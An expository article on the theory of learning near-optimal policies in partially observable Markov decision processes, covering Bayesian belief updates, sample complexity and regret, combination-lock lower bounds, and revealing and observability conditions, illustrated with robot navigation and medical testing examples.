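# Learning near-optimal policies in partially observable environments: algorithms and lower bounds

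## Acting and learning when the state is hidden

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step in an environment whose state it cannot see. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, often noisily, and its actions change the state. *The Value Function Semi-Algebraic Set in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) traces the model to Karl Johan Åström's 1965 work and to Smallwood and Sondik's 1973 theory for tasks of fixed length. Robotics has since become one of its main fields of use. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys applications that range from navigation and search to autonomous driving. Medicine is another main field, because physicians seldom see a disease directly.

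Much of the work on POMDPs concerns planning, which means working out good behaviour from a full description of the environment. The problem is harder when the agent starts without this description and has to discover by trial how the environment responds. An algorithm proven to succeed within a certain number of trials gives an upper bound on the number needed. A lower bound is a proof that every possible algorithm needs at least a certain number of trials on some problem in the class.

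### The parts of a POMDP

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the model with a robot that travels between corridor junctions in a large office building. Its moves sometimes fail or overshoot, and a T-junction sometimes looks like an L-junction to its sensors. *Examining chronic kidney disease screening frequency among diabetics* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives a clinical example. Every three months, a physician decides whether to test a patient with diabetes for chronic kidney disease, which can advance for a long time without symptoms.

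| Part of the model | Robot | Clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Latent states (S of them) | True location in the building | Ten health states: no kidney disease, eight combinations of disease stage and protein in the urine, death |
| Actions (A of them) | Move, turn, stop to read a sign | Test, or wait three months |
| Observations (O of them) | What the junction looks like | The test result, if there was a test |
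| Transition probabilities | Chance that a move succeeds, stalls or overshoots | Chance that the disease advances in three months |
| Emission probabilities | Chance that a T-junction looks like an L-junction | Chance of each result in each health state |
| Reward | Reaching the goal, less time and energy | Years of healthy life, valued in dollars, less costs |
| Horizon (H steps) | Steps allowed for one trip | 220 quarterly decisions between the ages of 30 and 85 |

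The last part of the definition is a probability distribution over the starting state. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a single step as follows. At step h the environment is in a latent state s and emits an observation o, drawn from the emission probabilities for s. The agent chooses an action a and collects a reward. The environment then moves to a new latent state s′, drawn from the transition probabilities for s and a, and step h + 1 begins. After H steps the episode ends and the environment resets. An episode is one trip for the robot and one patient for the clinician.

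"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on the earlier past. Kaelbling and colleagues let the observation depend on the action just taken as well as on the state, which suits a clinician who sees a result only after ordering a test. Including the last action in the state has the same effect. The state can be hidden even when the sensor is accurate. In their main model, Wu and colleagues treat the kidney test as perfectly accurate, and the physician is uncertain because the disease may have changed since the last test.

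### What the belief keeps of the history

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. If the robot could see its location, a rule that maps locations to actions would be enough. When the location is hidden, Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a rule based only on the latest observation makes the robot do the same thing in every place that looks the same. Some randomness in the choice helps it escape endless loops, but to act well it has to remember its past actions and observations. So the best policy is in general a function of the whole history of observations and actions.

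With two actions and two possible observations, there are already about 550 billion different histories by the twentieth step. The agent does not need to keep the whole history, because the belief, which is the probability of each latent state given the history, contains everything in the history that bears on the future. Future states, observations and rewards depend on the past only through the present state, so two histories that lead to the same belief at the same step offer the same prospects under any plan. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

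The agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule. If b is the old belief, a the action and o the new observation, the new probability of state s′ is

b′(s′) = P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a).

The sum applies the transition probabilities to the old belief to predict the next state, and the factor P(o | s′) reweights each possible state by how likely the observation is in that state. The divisor makes the new probabilities add up to one.

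Kaelbling and colleagues work this through for a corridor of four squares, where the third is the goal and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the robot stays put if it hits a wall. At first the robot gives probability 1/3 to each ordinary square. After it moves east, the transition step puts a third of the probability on the goal. The robot does not see the goal, so it sets that probability to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The belief is now 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45 from west to east. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot is probably in the square east of the goal, although neither observation alone identifies its square.

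Medical testing gives an even simpler case, since a patient's disease status barely changes between two tests in the same week and the transition step disappears. Take a disease with a prevalence of 10%, and a test with a sensitivity of 80% (the share of ill patients who test positive) and a specificity of 90% (the share of healthy patients who test negative). These two numbers are the emission probabilities. After one positive result the belief is

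0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 ÷ 0.17 ≈ 47%.

*Bayesian updating and sequential testing* (Balayla, 2022) gives the same formula for n positive results in a row, with sensitivity and false-positive rate each raised to the power n. With n = 2, the belief is 0.064 ÷ 0.073, or about 88%. If the first test had been negative and the second positive, the belief would be 16%. A clinician who went by the latest result alone would treat these two patients alike, because it is positive in both cases. The order of the two results makes no difference here, so the belief loses nothing by omitting it.

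The 88% figure assumes that the second test is independent of the first given the patient's true condition. Balayla warns that repeating the same test soon afterwards under the same conditions may not meet this assumption. If some substance in the patient's blood caused the first false positive and would cause a second, the repeat adds no information and the belief should stay at 47%. A POMDP can represent this only by including the interfering substance in the latent state. That increases S, and the number of trials needed for learning depends on S.

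The best action depends on the stakes as well as the belief. Suppose that treating an ill patient gains 2 units of benefit and treating a healthy one loses 3. Treatment is then worthwhile only if the probability of illness is above 3 ÷ (2 + 3) = 60%, so at 47% the clinician should hold off. *DECIDE-Lab* (Allenbrand, 2026) applies this threshold formula to the ordering of laboratory tests. If a second test is available, the clinician can treat only if it comes back positive, which gains about 0.59 units on average, before subtracting the cost of the test. If the threshold were 10%, the second test would be worthless, because the probability would stay above 10% whatever the result. Allenbrand proves that, in general, a test has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the action.

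A POMDP models actions that gather information in the same way as all other actions. Reading a sign and walking down a corridor both change the state, or at least use up time, and both change the agent's belief. The best policy accounts for these effects together over all remaining steps.

### Planning and learning

An agent that knows the model can treat its belief as the state. The agent can always see its belief, which evolves by a known rule, so the POMDP becomes an ordinary decision problem with a continuum of states. Solving this problem exactly is computationally hard but requires no trials. Kaelbling and colleagues state that planning starts from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics" and a reward structure. Practical planners relax this requirement only a little. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) describes several standard approximate solvers, all of which need either the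 model or a simulator of it. In the kidney study, Wu and colleagues also planned from a model. They assembled their probabilities beforehand from national datasets, the medical literature and a simulation of disease progression, then computed a policy that tests more often after the age of 40 than the usual once a year.

A learner does not know those probabilities, so it cannot compute its belief. Every term of Bayes' update except the old belief comes from the unknown model, and so does the first belief. An error in the model therefore carries over to the belief. If the specificity in the example were 99% instead of 90%, one positive result would mean a 90% chance of disease.

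The learner also cannot estimate the missing numbers by counting. When states are visible, it can record how often action a in state s led to s′ and use the observed fraction, but it cannot count transitions between states it does not see. A clinic that tests every patient once and never finds out who was ill has the same problem. With the numbers above, 17% of its tests come back positive. But the share is also 17% if the prevalence is 20%, the sensitivity 65% and the specificity 95%, and a positive result then means a 76% chance of disease, compared with 47% under the first model. Single tests cannot distinguish the two models, however many the clinic runs. Testing each patient twice can, because 7.3% of patients test positive twice under the first model and 8.65% under the second, but a difference that small takes well over a thousand patients to detect reliably. The history therefore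 has a second use for the learner, because it contains the correlations between observations from which the learner has to infer the model.

### Sample complexity and regret

V(π) denotes the expected total reward of policy π over one episode, and V* denotes the highest value that any policy can achieve. The benchmark V* is the value achieved by an optimal agent that knows the model but, like the learner, does not see the state. Comparing the learner with an agent that sees the state would be unfair, because no amount of learning would let the learner see it too.

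A policy π is ε-optimal if V* − V(π) ≤ ε. The sample complexity of an algorithm is the number of episodes it needs to output an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small tolerated chance of failure. This kind of guarantee is called PAC, for "probably approximately correct". Performance during the learning episodes does not count. For example, if a clinic tried out protocols on its first thousand patients, this measure would consider only how good the final protocol was, not how those patients fared.

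Regret counts those patients. If the agent plays policies π₁, …, π_K in K episodes, then

Regret(K) = Σₖ (V* − V(πₖ)).

An agent that never improves has regret proportional to K. When an agent learns, its regret grows more slowly than K, for instance as √K, so its average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

Low regret implies a good final policy. After K episodes, the agent can stop and output a mixture of the policies it has played, which is followed by drawing one of the K uniformly at random at the start of an episode and using it to the end. The expected value of this mixture is the average of the K policies' values, so it falls short of V* by Regret(K) ÷ K. (This would not generally hold if the agent instead averaged the action probabilities separately at each step.) If regret is at most C√K, the shortfall is at most C ÷ √K, and K = C² ÷ ε² episodes are enough to reduce it to ε.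 The argument makes no assumptions about states, and Chen and colleagues use it for POMDPs in their 2023 paper.

To turn this average into a guarantee for one policy, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, draw one of the K policies at random and apply Markov's inequality, which bounds the chance that a non-negative quantity far exceeds its mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall of the drawn policy is at most the expected regret divided by Kδ. At δ = 5%, this bound is twenty times the average, and making up for that factor takes 400 times as many episodes. When δ is small, repeating the whole run takes fewer episodes. If each run produces a good policy with probability one half, five independent runs all fail with a probability of only about 3%, and the agent can then play each of the five candidates for a while and keep the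 best. The number of episodes needed then grows with log(1/δ), apart from those spent comparing candidates.

The converse implication is weaker, because sample complexity does not measure the reward earned during learning. An algorithm may find an ε-optimal policy in few episodes while earning almost no reward in them.

### The yardstick: problems with a visible state

A POMDP whose observation is the state itself is an ordinary Markov decision process. The amount of data needed to learn a near-optimal policy in these fully observed problems is known almost exactly, so they are the natural standard of comparison. That amount depends on how the learner gets its data. An online learner plays whole episodes and sees only what lies on its path. A learner with a generative model, in effect a perfect simulator, can sample from any state and action. An offline learner works from a fixed set of records.

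Take online learning first, with rewards between 0 and 1 at every step and transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. The 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues gives an algorithm that finds an ε-optimal policy, up to logarithmic factors, within

SAH³ ÷ ε² episodes.

The corresponding regret is √(SAH³K), and for K ≥ SAH no algorithm can do better than a constant times this on every problem.

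A simplified version of the lower-bound construction shows where the factors come from. It has a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step and a dead end that gives none. In the good state, every action leads to the dead end with probability 1/H, except that at each step one unknown action lowers this probability by ε/H². Missing that action loses about ε/H² times the remaining reward, which is of order H, so the losses over H steps add up to about ε. Distinguishing a probability of 1/H from one smaller by ε/H² takes about H³/ε² observations. Having to try A actions adds a factor of A. Using S/2 copies of the problem, with each episode starting in one of them at random, adds the factor of S. The H separate steps add no further factor because one episode can supply an observation for each of them.

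*Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) removed the logarithms for large K. Earlier algorithms added an uncertainty bonus to each estimated value, with a safety margin large enough for the bonus to hold in all episodes at once. That margin introduced the logarithm of K. Zamir and colleagues let the margin shrink as visits to a state and action accumulate, and show that the occasional underestimates this permits add no more regret than the leading term. Their expected regret is at most a constant times √(H³SAK) + H³S²A(log K)². The first term dominates once K exceeds roughly H³S³A, up to logarithms. For sufficiently small ε, and δ not extremely small, their sample complexity of H³SA log(1/δ) ÷ ε² also matches the lower bound up to a constant.

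For example, 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and a tolerated loss ε of 1 out of a possible 20 give 8 million episodes, ignoring constants. Doubling the number of states doubles this figure, and halving ε quadruples it. These are worst-case numbers, and easier problems need far fewer episodes. Many POMDP papers, including Chen et al. (2023), scale rewards so that an episode's total reward is at most 1. The rate is then HSA ÷ ε², and the tolerated loss in this example becomes 0.05, which still gives 8 million episodes.

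With a generative model, the rates have the same form. *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (Zurek and Chen, 2026) studies tasks without a fixed end, in which a reward t steps ahead counts only γᵗ as much as one now. It shows that SA log(SA/δ) ÷ ((1 − γ)³ε²) sampled transitions are enough, with 1/(1 − γ) taking the place of the horizon. For tasks judged by their long-run average reward, the factor 1/(1 − γ)³ is replaced by the diameter, which is the longest expected travel time between two states when the agent takes the best route. Both rates are exact up to constants, though the matching lower bounds cover only learners that fix in advance how often to sample each state and action.

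In episodic tasks where the agent observes the state, access to a generative model does not improve on the worst-case rate of online learning, up to logarithmic factors, according to the 2026 monograph. Exploration therefore requires almost no extra data in the worst case, even though an online agent must travel to a state before it can learn anything about it. No comparable result holds for POMDPs in general, where the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the horizon H.

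## Why some hidden-state problems need exponentially many trials

A lower bound must hold for every possible algorithm, so its proof limits how much information an episode can provide, however the learner uses it. The standard example of a problem that needs exponentially many episodes is the combination lock. It has only two latent states at each step, so its difficulty does not come from the size of the problem.

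### How to prove a lower bound

The proof starts with a family of environments that differ in one hidden fact. If the learner must know this fact to act well, but each episode reveals very little about it, after too few episodes the learner can only guess.

The simplest family uses casinos with N slot machines. In each casino, one machine pays out with probability 1/2 + ε and the others with probability 1/2. The family contains N casinos, one for each possible position of the better machine. The learner has to name that machine after T plays.

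The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two models P and Q of the same random outcome is the average evidence that one observation gives for P over Q when P is true. It equals the average of log(P(x) ÷ Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P, and it is zero only if the models agree. If P is a machine that pays out 50% of the time and Q is one that pays out 60% of the time, a payout contributes log(0.5 ÷ 0.6) = −0.18, which favours Q, and a losing play contributes log(0.5 ÷ 0.4) = 0.22. The average is 0.02. For a general gap ε it is −½ log(1 − 4ε²), or about 2ε² when ε is small. Halving a small gap therefore cuts the information per play to about a quarter, which is why sample complexity bounds contain the factor 1/ε².

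Divergences from successive plays add up, even if the learner chooses each machine based on earlier results. A play adds nothing if its outcomes have the same probabilities under both models. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event, such as "the learner names machine 7", can differ between the two models by at most √(KL ÷ 2), where KL is the total divergence. If each play adds 0.02, it takes at least 25 plays for the probability of any conclusion to differ by one half. The same calculation explains the H³/ε² observations in the lower bound for visible states, because the divergence between a probability of 1/H and one smaller by ε/H² is about ε²/(2H³).

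Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, carry out the argument for N machines. They compare each casino with a reference casino where every machine pays out half the time. There the learner has nothing to find, so averaged over the machines, its chance of naming any given one is 1/N. It also plays each machine T/N times on average. Making one machine better changes the learner's results only through the plays of that machine. Adding up the divergence over those plays, applying Pinsker's inequality and averaging over the N casinos gives

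chance of naming the better machine ≤ 1/N + ½ √(−log(1 − 4ε²) × T/N).

For small ε the second term is about ε√(T/N), so the learner needs T to be of order N/ε² to do much better than guessing. Krishnamurthy and colleagues give this bound with an explicit constant. For ε up to about 0.35 and any N ≥ 2, a learner with at most N ÷ (72ε²) plays fails with probability at least one third. Randomising does not help the learner, because a randomised algorithm amounts to choosing a deterministic one at random, and the bound holds for every deterministic algorithm.

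The bound is on the average over the family, so it guarantees that every algorithm does badly in at least one casino. It does not show that any particular casino is hard for all algorithms. An algorithm that always names machine 7 needs no plays if machine 7 is the better one, but it is wrong in the other N − 1 casinos.

### The combination lock

Adding a combination lock turns this casino into a POMDP. The agent starts each episode in a good latent state. At each of the first H − 1 steps, one secret action keeps it there, and every other action sends it to a bad state that it can't leave. Both states emit the same observation. The only reward comes at step H, when the agent receives 1 with probability 1/2 + ε if it is still in the good state and with probability 1/2 if it is in the bad one.

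The learner may know all of this except the secret actions. Since the observations never vary, a policy has nothing to react to, and every deterministic policy amounts to a fixed sequence of H − 1 actions. There are A^(H−1) such sequences, and playing one of them is like playing one slot machine. A sequence with all but one action right pays no better than a sequence with every action wrong, so the learner cannot approach the answer step by step. A policy within ε/2 of the best must follow the secret sequence at least half the time, which means that finding such a policy is as hard as finding the better machine, up to a constant. With N = A^(H−1), the bound becomes

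A^(H−1) ÷ ε² episodes, up to a constant.

With 4 actions and 10 steps there are 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences, and at ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 26 million episodes. The inequality above, with its constants, gives a minimum of at least 11 million for a two-thirds chance of naming the right sequence. With 20 steps, the formula gives about 27 trillion. A clinical equivalent of the 10-step lock would be a treatment with nine successive choices among four drugs and no measurements along the way, where one sequence cures 60% of patients and all others cure 50%. Finding that sequence would take millions of patients.

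If the agent could see the state, the rate HSA/ε² would give 8,000 episodes, again up to constants. This lock would take fewer, because the agent would notice each wrong action immediately. With three wrong actions at each of nine steps, it would know the whole sequence after at most 27 failed episodes.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues use a slightly different lock, where the last action must also be right, so their bound is of order A^H/ε². They also show that two natural kinds of help don't remove the exponential dependence on their own. The first is to ask only for the best policy that uses just the current observation. In the lock, the observation identifies the step, so such a policy can already produce any action sequence, and the learner still has A^H candidates. The second is to give the learner a list of A^H functions that predict future reward from the history, one of which is guaranteed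 to be correct. The learner must still find out which one. Combining the two does help when transitions are deterministic. If the current observation and action are enough to predict the best achievable future reward, and the learner has a list of candidate predictors that includes the right one, the paper's algorithm needs a number of episodes polynomial in S, A, H and 1/ε and logarithmic in the length of the list.

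The observations in a lock can vary without revealing whether the agent is in a good state. Jin, Kakade and colleagues (2020), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs*, use two good states and two bad ones. Until the last step, the observation shows only whether the agent is in the first or second state of its pair, which the environment picks at random at every step. The agent earns a reward only if it ends in a good state, which the last observation reveals. Any algorithm needs on the order of A^(H−1) episodes to find a 1/4-optimal policy with probability one half. This bound does not depend on ε because a single success identifies the secret sequence.

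In a second version, Jin and colleagues replace one of the two observations with four, one of which is drawn at random each time. There are now five possible observations for four states, but the bound stays the same. Having more possible observations than states does not help unless their probabilities differ between good and bad states.

The lock also implies a lower bound on regret. Regret of C√K implies a sample complexity of about C²/ε², so C must be at least of order √(A^(H−1)), which is 512 in the example. The √K rate is also a poor guide to the early episodes. If only the secret sequence earns a reward, the learner will more likely than not earn nothing in its first 100,000 episodes.

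### What exhaustive search achieves

A learner can open the lock by playing every sequence often enough to estimate its success rate. Testing every policy this way would take far more trials in other POMDPs, where the best policies react to observations. Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* that the number of such policies is doubly exponential in the number of steps. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, a deterministic policy has to specify an action for each of 2,046 observation sequences, so there are 2²⁰⁴⁶ possible policies, a number with more than 600 digits.

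The learner can use each episode to evaluate many of these policies instead of testing them one at a time. In *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999) start with a simulator that can begin from any state. They build a tree that branches on every action at every step and records one simulated outcome for each branch. Any policy traces a path through the tree, so one tree gives a sample of every policy's reward. The number of trees needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, though each tree has exponentially many branches. Kearns and colleagues then obtain essentially the same result without the simulator, using ordinary episodes in which the agent acts at random.

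Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a short version of the random-action method. The learner picks every action uniformly at random. To evaluate a policy π afterwards, it keeps the episodes in which all H actions happen to be those that π would have chosen given the observations. A given episode qualifies with probability 1/A^H, so the estimate is

value of π ≈ A^H × (total reward in the matching episodes) ÷ (number of all episodes).

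With 4 actions and 10 steps, about one random episode in a million matches a given policy. About 105 million random episodes then give each policy about 100 matches, which is the 1/ε² needed for an accuracy ε of about 0.1. Comparing a set Π of policies at this accuracy multiplies the number of episodes needed by log |Π|, where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. For A actions and H steps, Li's bound is of order A^H log |Π| ÷ ε² episodes.

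If Π contained every possible policy, log |Π| would be exponential in H. A learner that knows S, A, O and H can use a smaller Π by laying a fine grid over all possible tables of transition and emission probabilities and keeping the best policy for each grid point. Some grid point lies close to the true model, so at least one policy in Π is nearly optimal. This makes log |Π| at most proportional to the number of table entries, about H(S²A + SO), times a logarithm that depends on the grid spacing. The total is then A^H/ε² episodes times a polynomial in S, A, O and H, up to logarithmic factors.

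This upper bound covers every POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations. Like the lock's lower bound, it grows by a factor of A with each added step and by a factor of four when ε is halved. Because of the lower bound, no later algorithm can avoid this exponential growth for POMDPs in general. The two bounds differ by the polynomial factor, which includes all the dependence on S and O.

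Even-Dar and colleagues study a harder setting, in which the environment never resets. Their agent creates approximate resets by following a fixed routine, such as acting at random for a while, until its starting point hardly matters. Each repetition of a suitable routine at least halves the influence of the starting point. Between these resets, the agent takes t random actions and records how often each history occurs. The number of runs needed does not depend on the number of latent states, but it is of order (AO)^(4t)/ε², up to logarithms. With four actions, two observations and t = 10, the factor (AO)^(4t) alone is about 10³⁶, so although the guarantee shows that learning is possible in principle, it has little practical use.

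Exhaustive search also uses exponentially many trials on some problems that don't need them. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) gives an example with one state and two actions. The learner could average the rewards of each action. If it instead keeps only the episodes that match a policy at every step, it discards all but one in 2^H of them. The survey calls this the "curse of horizon". An exponential upper bound therefore does not show that a problem is hard, which only a construction such as the lock can do.

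### What the lock assumes

The lock's difficulty depends on observations that carry no information about the latent state. Suppose instead that at every step a light came on with probability 60% in the good state and 50% in the bad one. The agent could try each of the four first actions many times, keep the one after which the light came on most often, and move on to the second step. With around 100 trials for each action at each of nine steps, it would need about 3,600 episodes, times a modest constant, compared with millions for the original lock. Rewards at earlier steps could guide the agent just as the light does, so the lock's difficulty also depends on delaying all reward until the last step.

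The bad state must also have no exit. If m right actions in a row always led back to the good state, the agent would have to get only the last m actions right, and the exponent would fall from H − 1 to m.

Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, call such instances "pathological" and stress that a learner can still solve large classes of POMDPs in polynomially many episodes. A robot in a corridor usually gets some evidence of a wrong turn before the trip ends, and a clinician can order tests during a treatment. The lower bound does not directly apply to these problems, but it rules out any guarantee that is polynomial in S, A, O, H and 1/ε and holds for all POMDPs.

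Choosing from a short list of candidate policies is one way to avoid needing exponentially many trials. Li gives a general lower bound of order min{A^H, |Π|, XA} ÷ ε², where X is the number of distinct situations the agent can tell apart, and a nearly matching upper bound. In a POMDP these situations are the histories, so X is usually exponential in H as well. But a clinic that only wants the best of 50 fixed protocols can test each one separately, which at ε = 0.1 takes about 5,000 patients, up to a logarithmic factor. The protocol it chooses can be no better than the best one on the list. Longer lists can also be manageable if their policies are suitably related. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) gives a set of policies for which min{A^H, |Π|, XA} is exponentially larger than the number of episodes needed.

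Giving the learner more control over where episodes start is a less reliable remedy. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) studies a setting where the learner can also start episodes from a second distribution over states, chosen to help it explore. The paper constructs a lock with two actions, in which the same key of √H actions repeats in each of √H blocks. The observations are so varied that the extra starting points do not reveal the key, and the learner still needs a number of episodes exponential in √H.

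Direct access to the state is far more effective. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) shows that a polynomial number of episodes is enough when the agent can choose to measure the latent state and the rewards satisfy a certain condition.

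## When observations tell hidden states apart

The combination lock is hard because its good and bad states look the same. A condition that excludes it must require the observations to distinguish the latent states to some degree. A lock can still be hard even if every two states look different. Suppose it has one good state, where a light is on 50% of the time, and two bad ones, where the light is on 20% and 80% of the time. If the environment picks one of the bad states with equal probability at every step, an agent that has left the good state still sees the light on half the time, independently from step to step. The agent then can't tell from the observations whether it took a wrong action, so the exponential lower bound applies again.

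### Mixtures and rank

In this lock, a mixture of the two bad states produces the same distribution of observations as the good state. A mixture is a probability distribution over latent states, like a belief. Liu and colleagues therefore start by requiring that any two mixtures with no state in common produce different distributions of observations. They prove that this is equivalent to the emission matrix having rank S.

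Let E be the emission matrix, with a row for each observation and a column for each state, so a mixture ν of states produces the observation probabilities Eν. If two mixtures with no common state produce the same probabilities, E maps their difference to zero, so its columns are linearly dependent and its rank is below S. Conversely, if the rank is below S, there is a non-zero vector z with Ez = 0. Every column of E sums to 1, so the entries of z have the same sum as those of Ez, which is zero. The positive entries of z therefore have the same total as the absolute values of the negative ones. Dividing both sets by that total gives two mixtures with no common state and the same observation probabilities. In the example with the light, z = (−1, ½, ½), so one mixture is the good state alone and the other is an equal mix of the two bad states.

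A matrix with O rows has rank at most O, so the requirement can hold only if there are at least as many observations as states. Researchers call such problems undercomplete and problems with more states than observations overcomplete.

Mixtures of states matter because random transitions create them. If the starting state and all transitions are deterministic, the agent's actions determine the state, so it is enough for every two states to have different observation probabilities. For this case, Jin and colleagues give an algorithm whose sample complexity depends on the smallest distance between the observation probabilities of any two states.

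### The width of the margin

Full rank does not guarantee that states are easy to distinguish. Two states that turn a light on with probabilities of 50% and 50.01% give a matrix of full rank, but telling them apart takes hundreds of millions of observations. The condition therefore uses the smallest singular value of E, which is the minimum of ‖Ex‖₂ over all vectors x of length 1. It is zero exactly when the rank is below S. A POMDP is α-revealing if this value is at least α at every step. Jin and colleagues brought this condition into the theory of exploration from work on hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs without actions.

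α limits how much errors grow when a learner infers states from observations. The learner estimates Eν from observed frequencies, and an error in that estimate can cause an error in ν up to 1/α times as large.

The medical test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has an emission matrix with columns (0.8, 0.2) for ill patients and (0.1, 0.9) for healthy ones. Its smallest singular value is about 0.69. A weaker sensor with columns (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) has a smallest singular value of 0.1. Suppose a clinic knows these error rates and wants to estimate the share p of patients who are ill. With the medical test, the share of positive results is 0.1 + 0.7p, so solving for p multiplies any error in this share by about 1.4. With the weak sensor, the share is 0.45 + 0.1p, and solving for p multiplies the error by 10. If about half the patients are ill, the clinic needs about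 200 results from the test or 10,000 from the weak sensor to estimate p with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so offsetting a factor of 1/α takes 1/α² times as many observations. Learning guarantees also contain the factor 1/α², and Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that no algorithm can avoid it when α is small. This factor is about 2 for the medical test and 100 for the weak sensor. If the other quantities are equal, a guarantee that requires 10,000 episodes with the test requires about 480,000 with the weak sensor.

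Sensors with the same α can differ greatly in quality. Liu and colleagues use one that reveals the state with probability α and otherwise returns a blank. With α = 0.1, its smallest singular value is 0.1, the same as the weak sensor's. If the state stays the same, this sensor has a 95% chance of revealing it within 28 readings. Counting the weak sensor's outputs takes about 270 readings to reach the same reliability. A bound stated in terms of α must hold for the worst sensor with that value.

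### Looking several steps ahead

In an overcomplete problem the single-step condition always fails, but later observations can still separate the states. The m-step emission-action matrix M has a column for each latent state and a row for each combination of m − 1 actions and m observations. Its entry for state s is

P(the next m observations are o | the present state is s, the next m − 1 actions are a).

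The matrix has A^(m−1) × O^m rows, a number that can exceed S even when O does not. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP m-step α-revealing if the smallest singular value of this matrix is at least α at every step from 1 to H − m + 1. With m = 1, this is the single-step condition. Rewards count as part of the observation, so a reward that depends on the state can help reveal it.

The robot in the corridor of four squares shows how actions contribute. It has four latent states but only two observations, since only the goal in the third square looks different. The squares differ in what the robot is likely to see after one move:

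| Present square | Chance of seeing the goal after moving east | After moving west |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A robot that only moves east cannot distinguish the fourth square from a mixture that gives the first square probability 8/9 and the second 1/9, since both lead to the goal 10% of the time. If it moves west, it reaches the goal 90% of the time from the fourth square and about 1% of the time from the mixture. The two-step matrix includes both moves and has rank 4, with a smallest singular value of about 0.77. The corridor is therefore two-step revealing, although neither move alone separates all the squares.

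Often a single sequence of actions is informative enough. Liu and colleagues prove that if, at each step, the rows for some action sequence have a smallest singular value of at least α, so does the whole matrix. This is because ‖Mx‖² is a sum of squares over all rows, so including the rows for other action sequences cannot decrease it. A clinical problem can therefore satisfy the condition with one good test, even if every other course of action is uninformative. For example, if a substance that stays in the blood turns one test positive as often as a chronic disease does, repeating that test cannot tell the two apart, however large m is, but a test that does not react to the substance can.

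The learner has to find the informative sequences by trying them, so the condition is useful only when m is much smaller than the episode length H. Liu and colleagues point out that a lock whose last observation shows whether the agent ended in the good state satisfies the m-step condition with m = H. The secret sequence is the informative one, so α is at least 1, yet learning still takes on the order of A^(m−1) episodes.

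A problem that qualifies for one value of m also qualifies for every larger value. Chen and colleagues show this by recovering the m-step matrix from the (m + 1)-step matrix. They fix the last action arbitrarily and sum the probabilities over all values of the last observation. Any method for inferring the state from m observations therefore works with m + 1, by ignoring the last one. They measure α in a norm that this summation cannot increase, so α does not fall either. If α were measured by singular values instead, it could fall by a factor of up to √(O/A). For example, suppose there are four actions, the present observation identifies the state, and the next observation is equally likely to be any of 100 values. Going from m = 1 to m = 2 then lowers α from 1 to 0.2, although no information is lost.

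The converse fails. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of states, where the environment alternates between the members of a pair. The states in one pair turn a light on with probabilities 0.5 and 0.8, and those in the other with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2. Two observations are enough to give all four states different distributions. But under an equal mixture of the two states with probability 0.5, every pair of observations has probability 1/4, and the same is true under an equal mixture of the other two states, so the example is not two-step revealing. A third observation separates the mixtures, because the first and third observations agree 68% of the time when starting from the states with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, compared with 50% for the other mixture. The three-step matrix has rank 4 and a smallest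 singular value of about 0.13.

### Distances between beliefs

A closely related condition compares beliefs directly. A POMDP is γ-observable if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

‖Eb − Eb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. For the medical test γ is 0.7. Beliefs of 10% and 47% that a patient is ill differ by 37 percentage points, and the chances of a positive result that they imply differ by 0.7 times as much, about 26 points. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, took the condition from earlier work on hidden Markov models. One of their examples is a sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise, which has γ = 1/2 however many states there are.

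Golowich and colleagues argue that the condition is practical because it restricts only the observations, and designers can often add or improve sensors even when they cannot change how the environment behaves. If the agent takes 25 independent readings from the weak sensor at each step instead of one, γ rises from 0.1 to nearly 0.4, and 1/γ² falls from 100 to about 7. Noise has the opposite effect. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) proves that randomly corrupting a sensor's output can never increase the distance between the observation distributions of two beliefs. If a faulty line flips 45% of the medical test's results, γ drops from 0.7 to 0.07.

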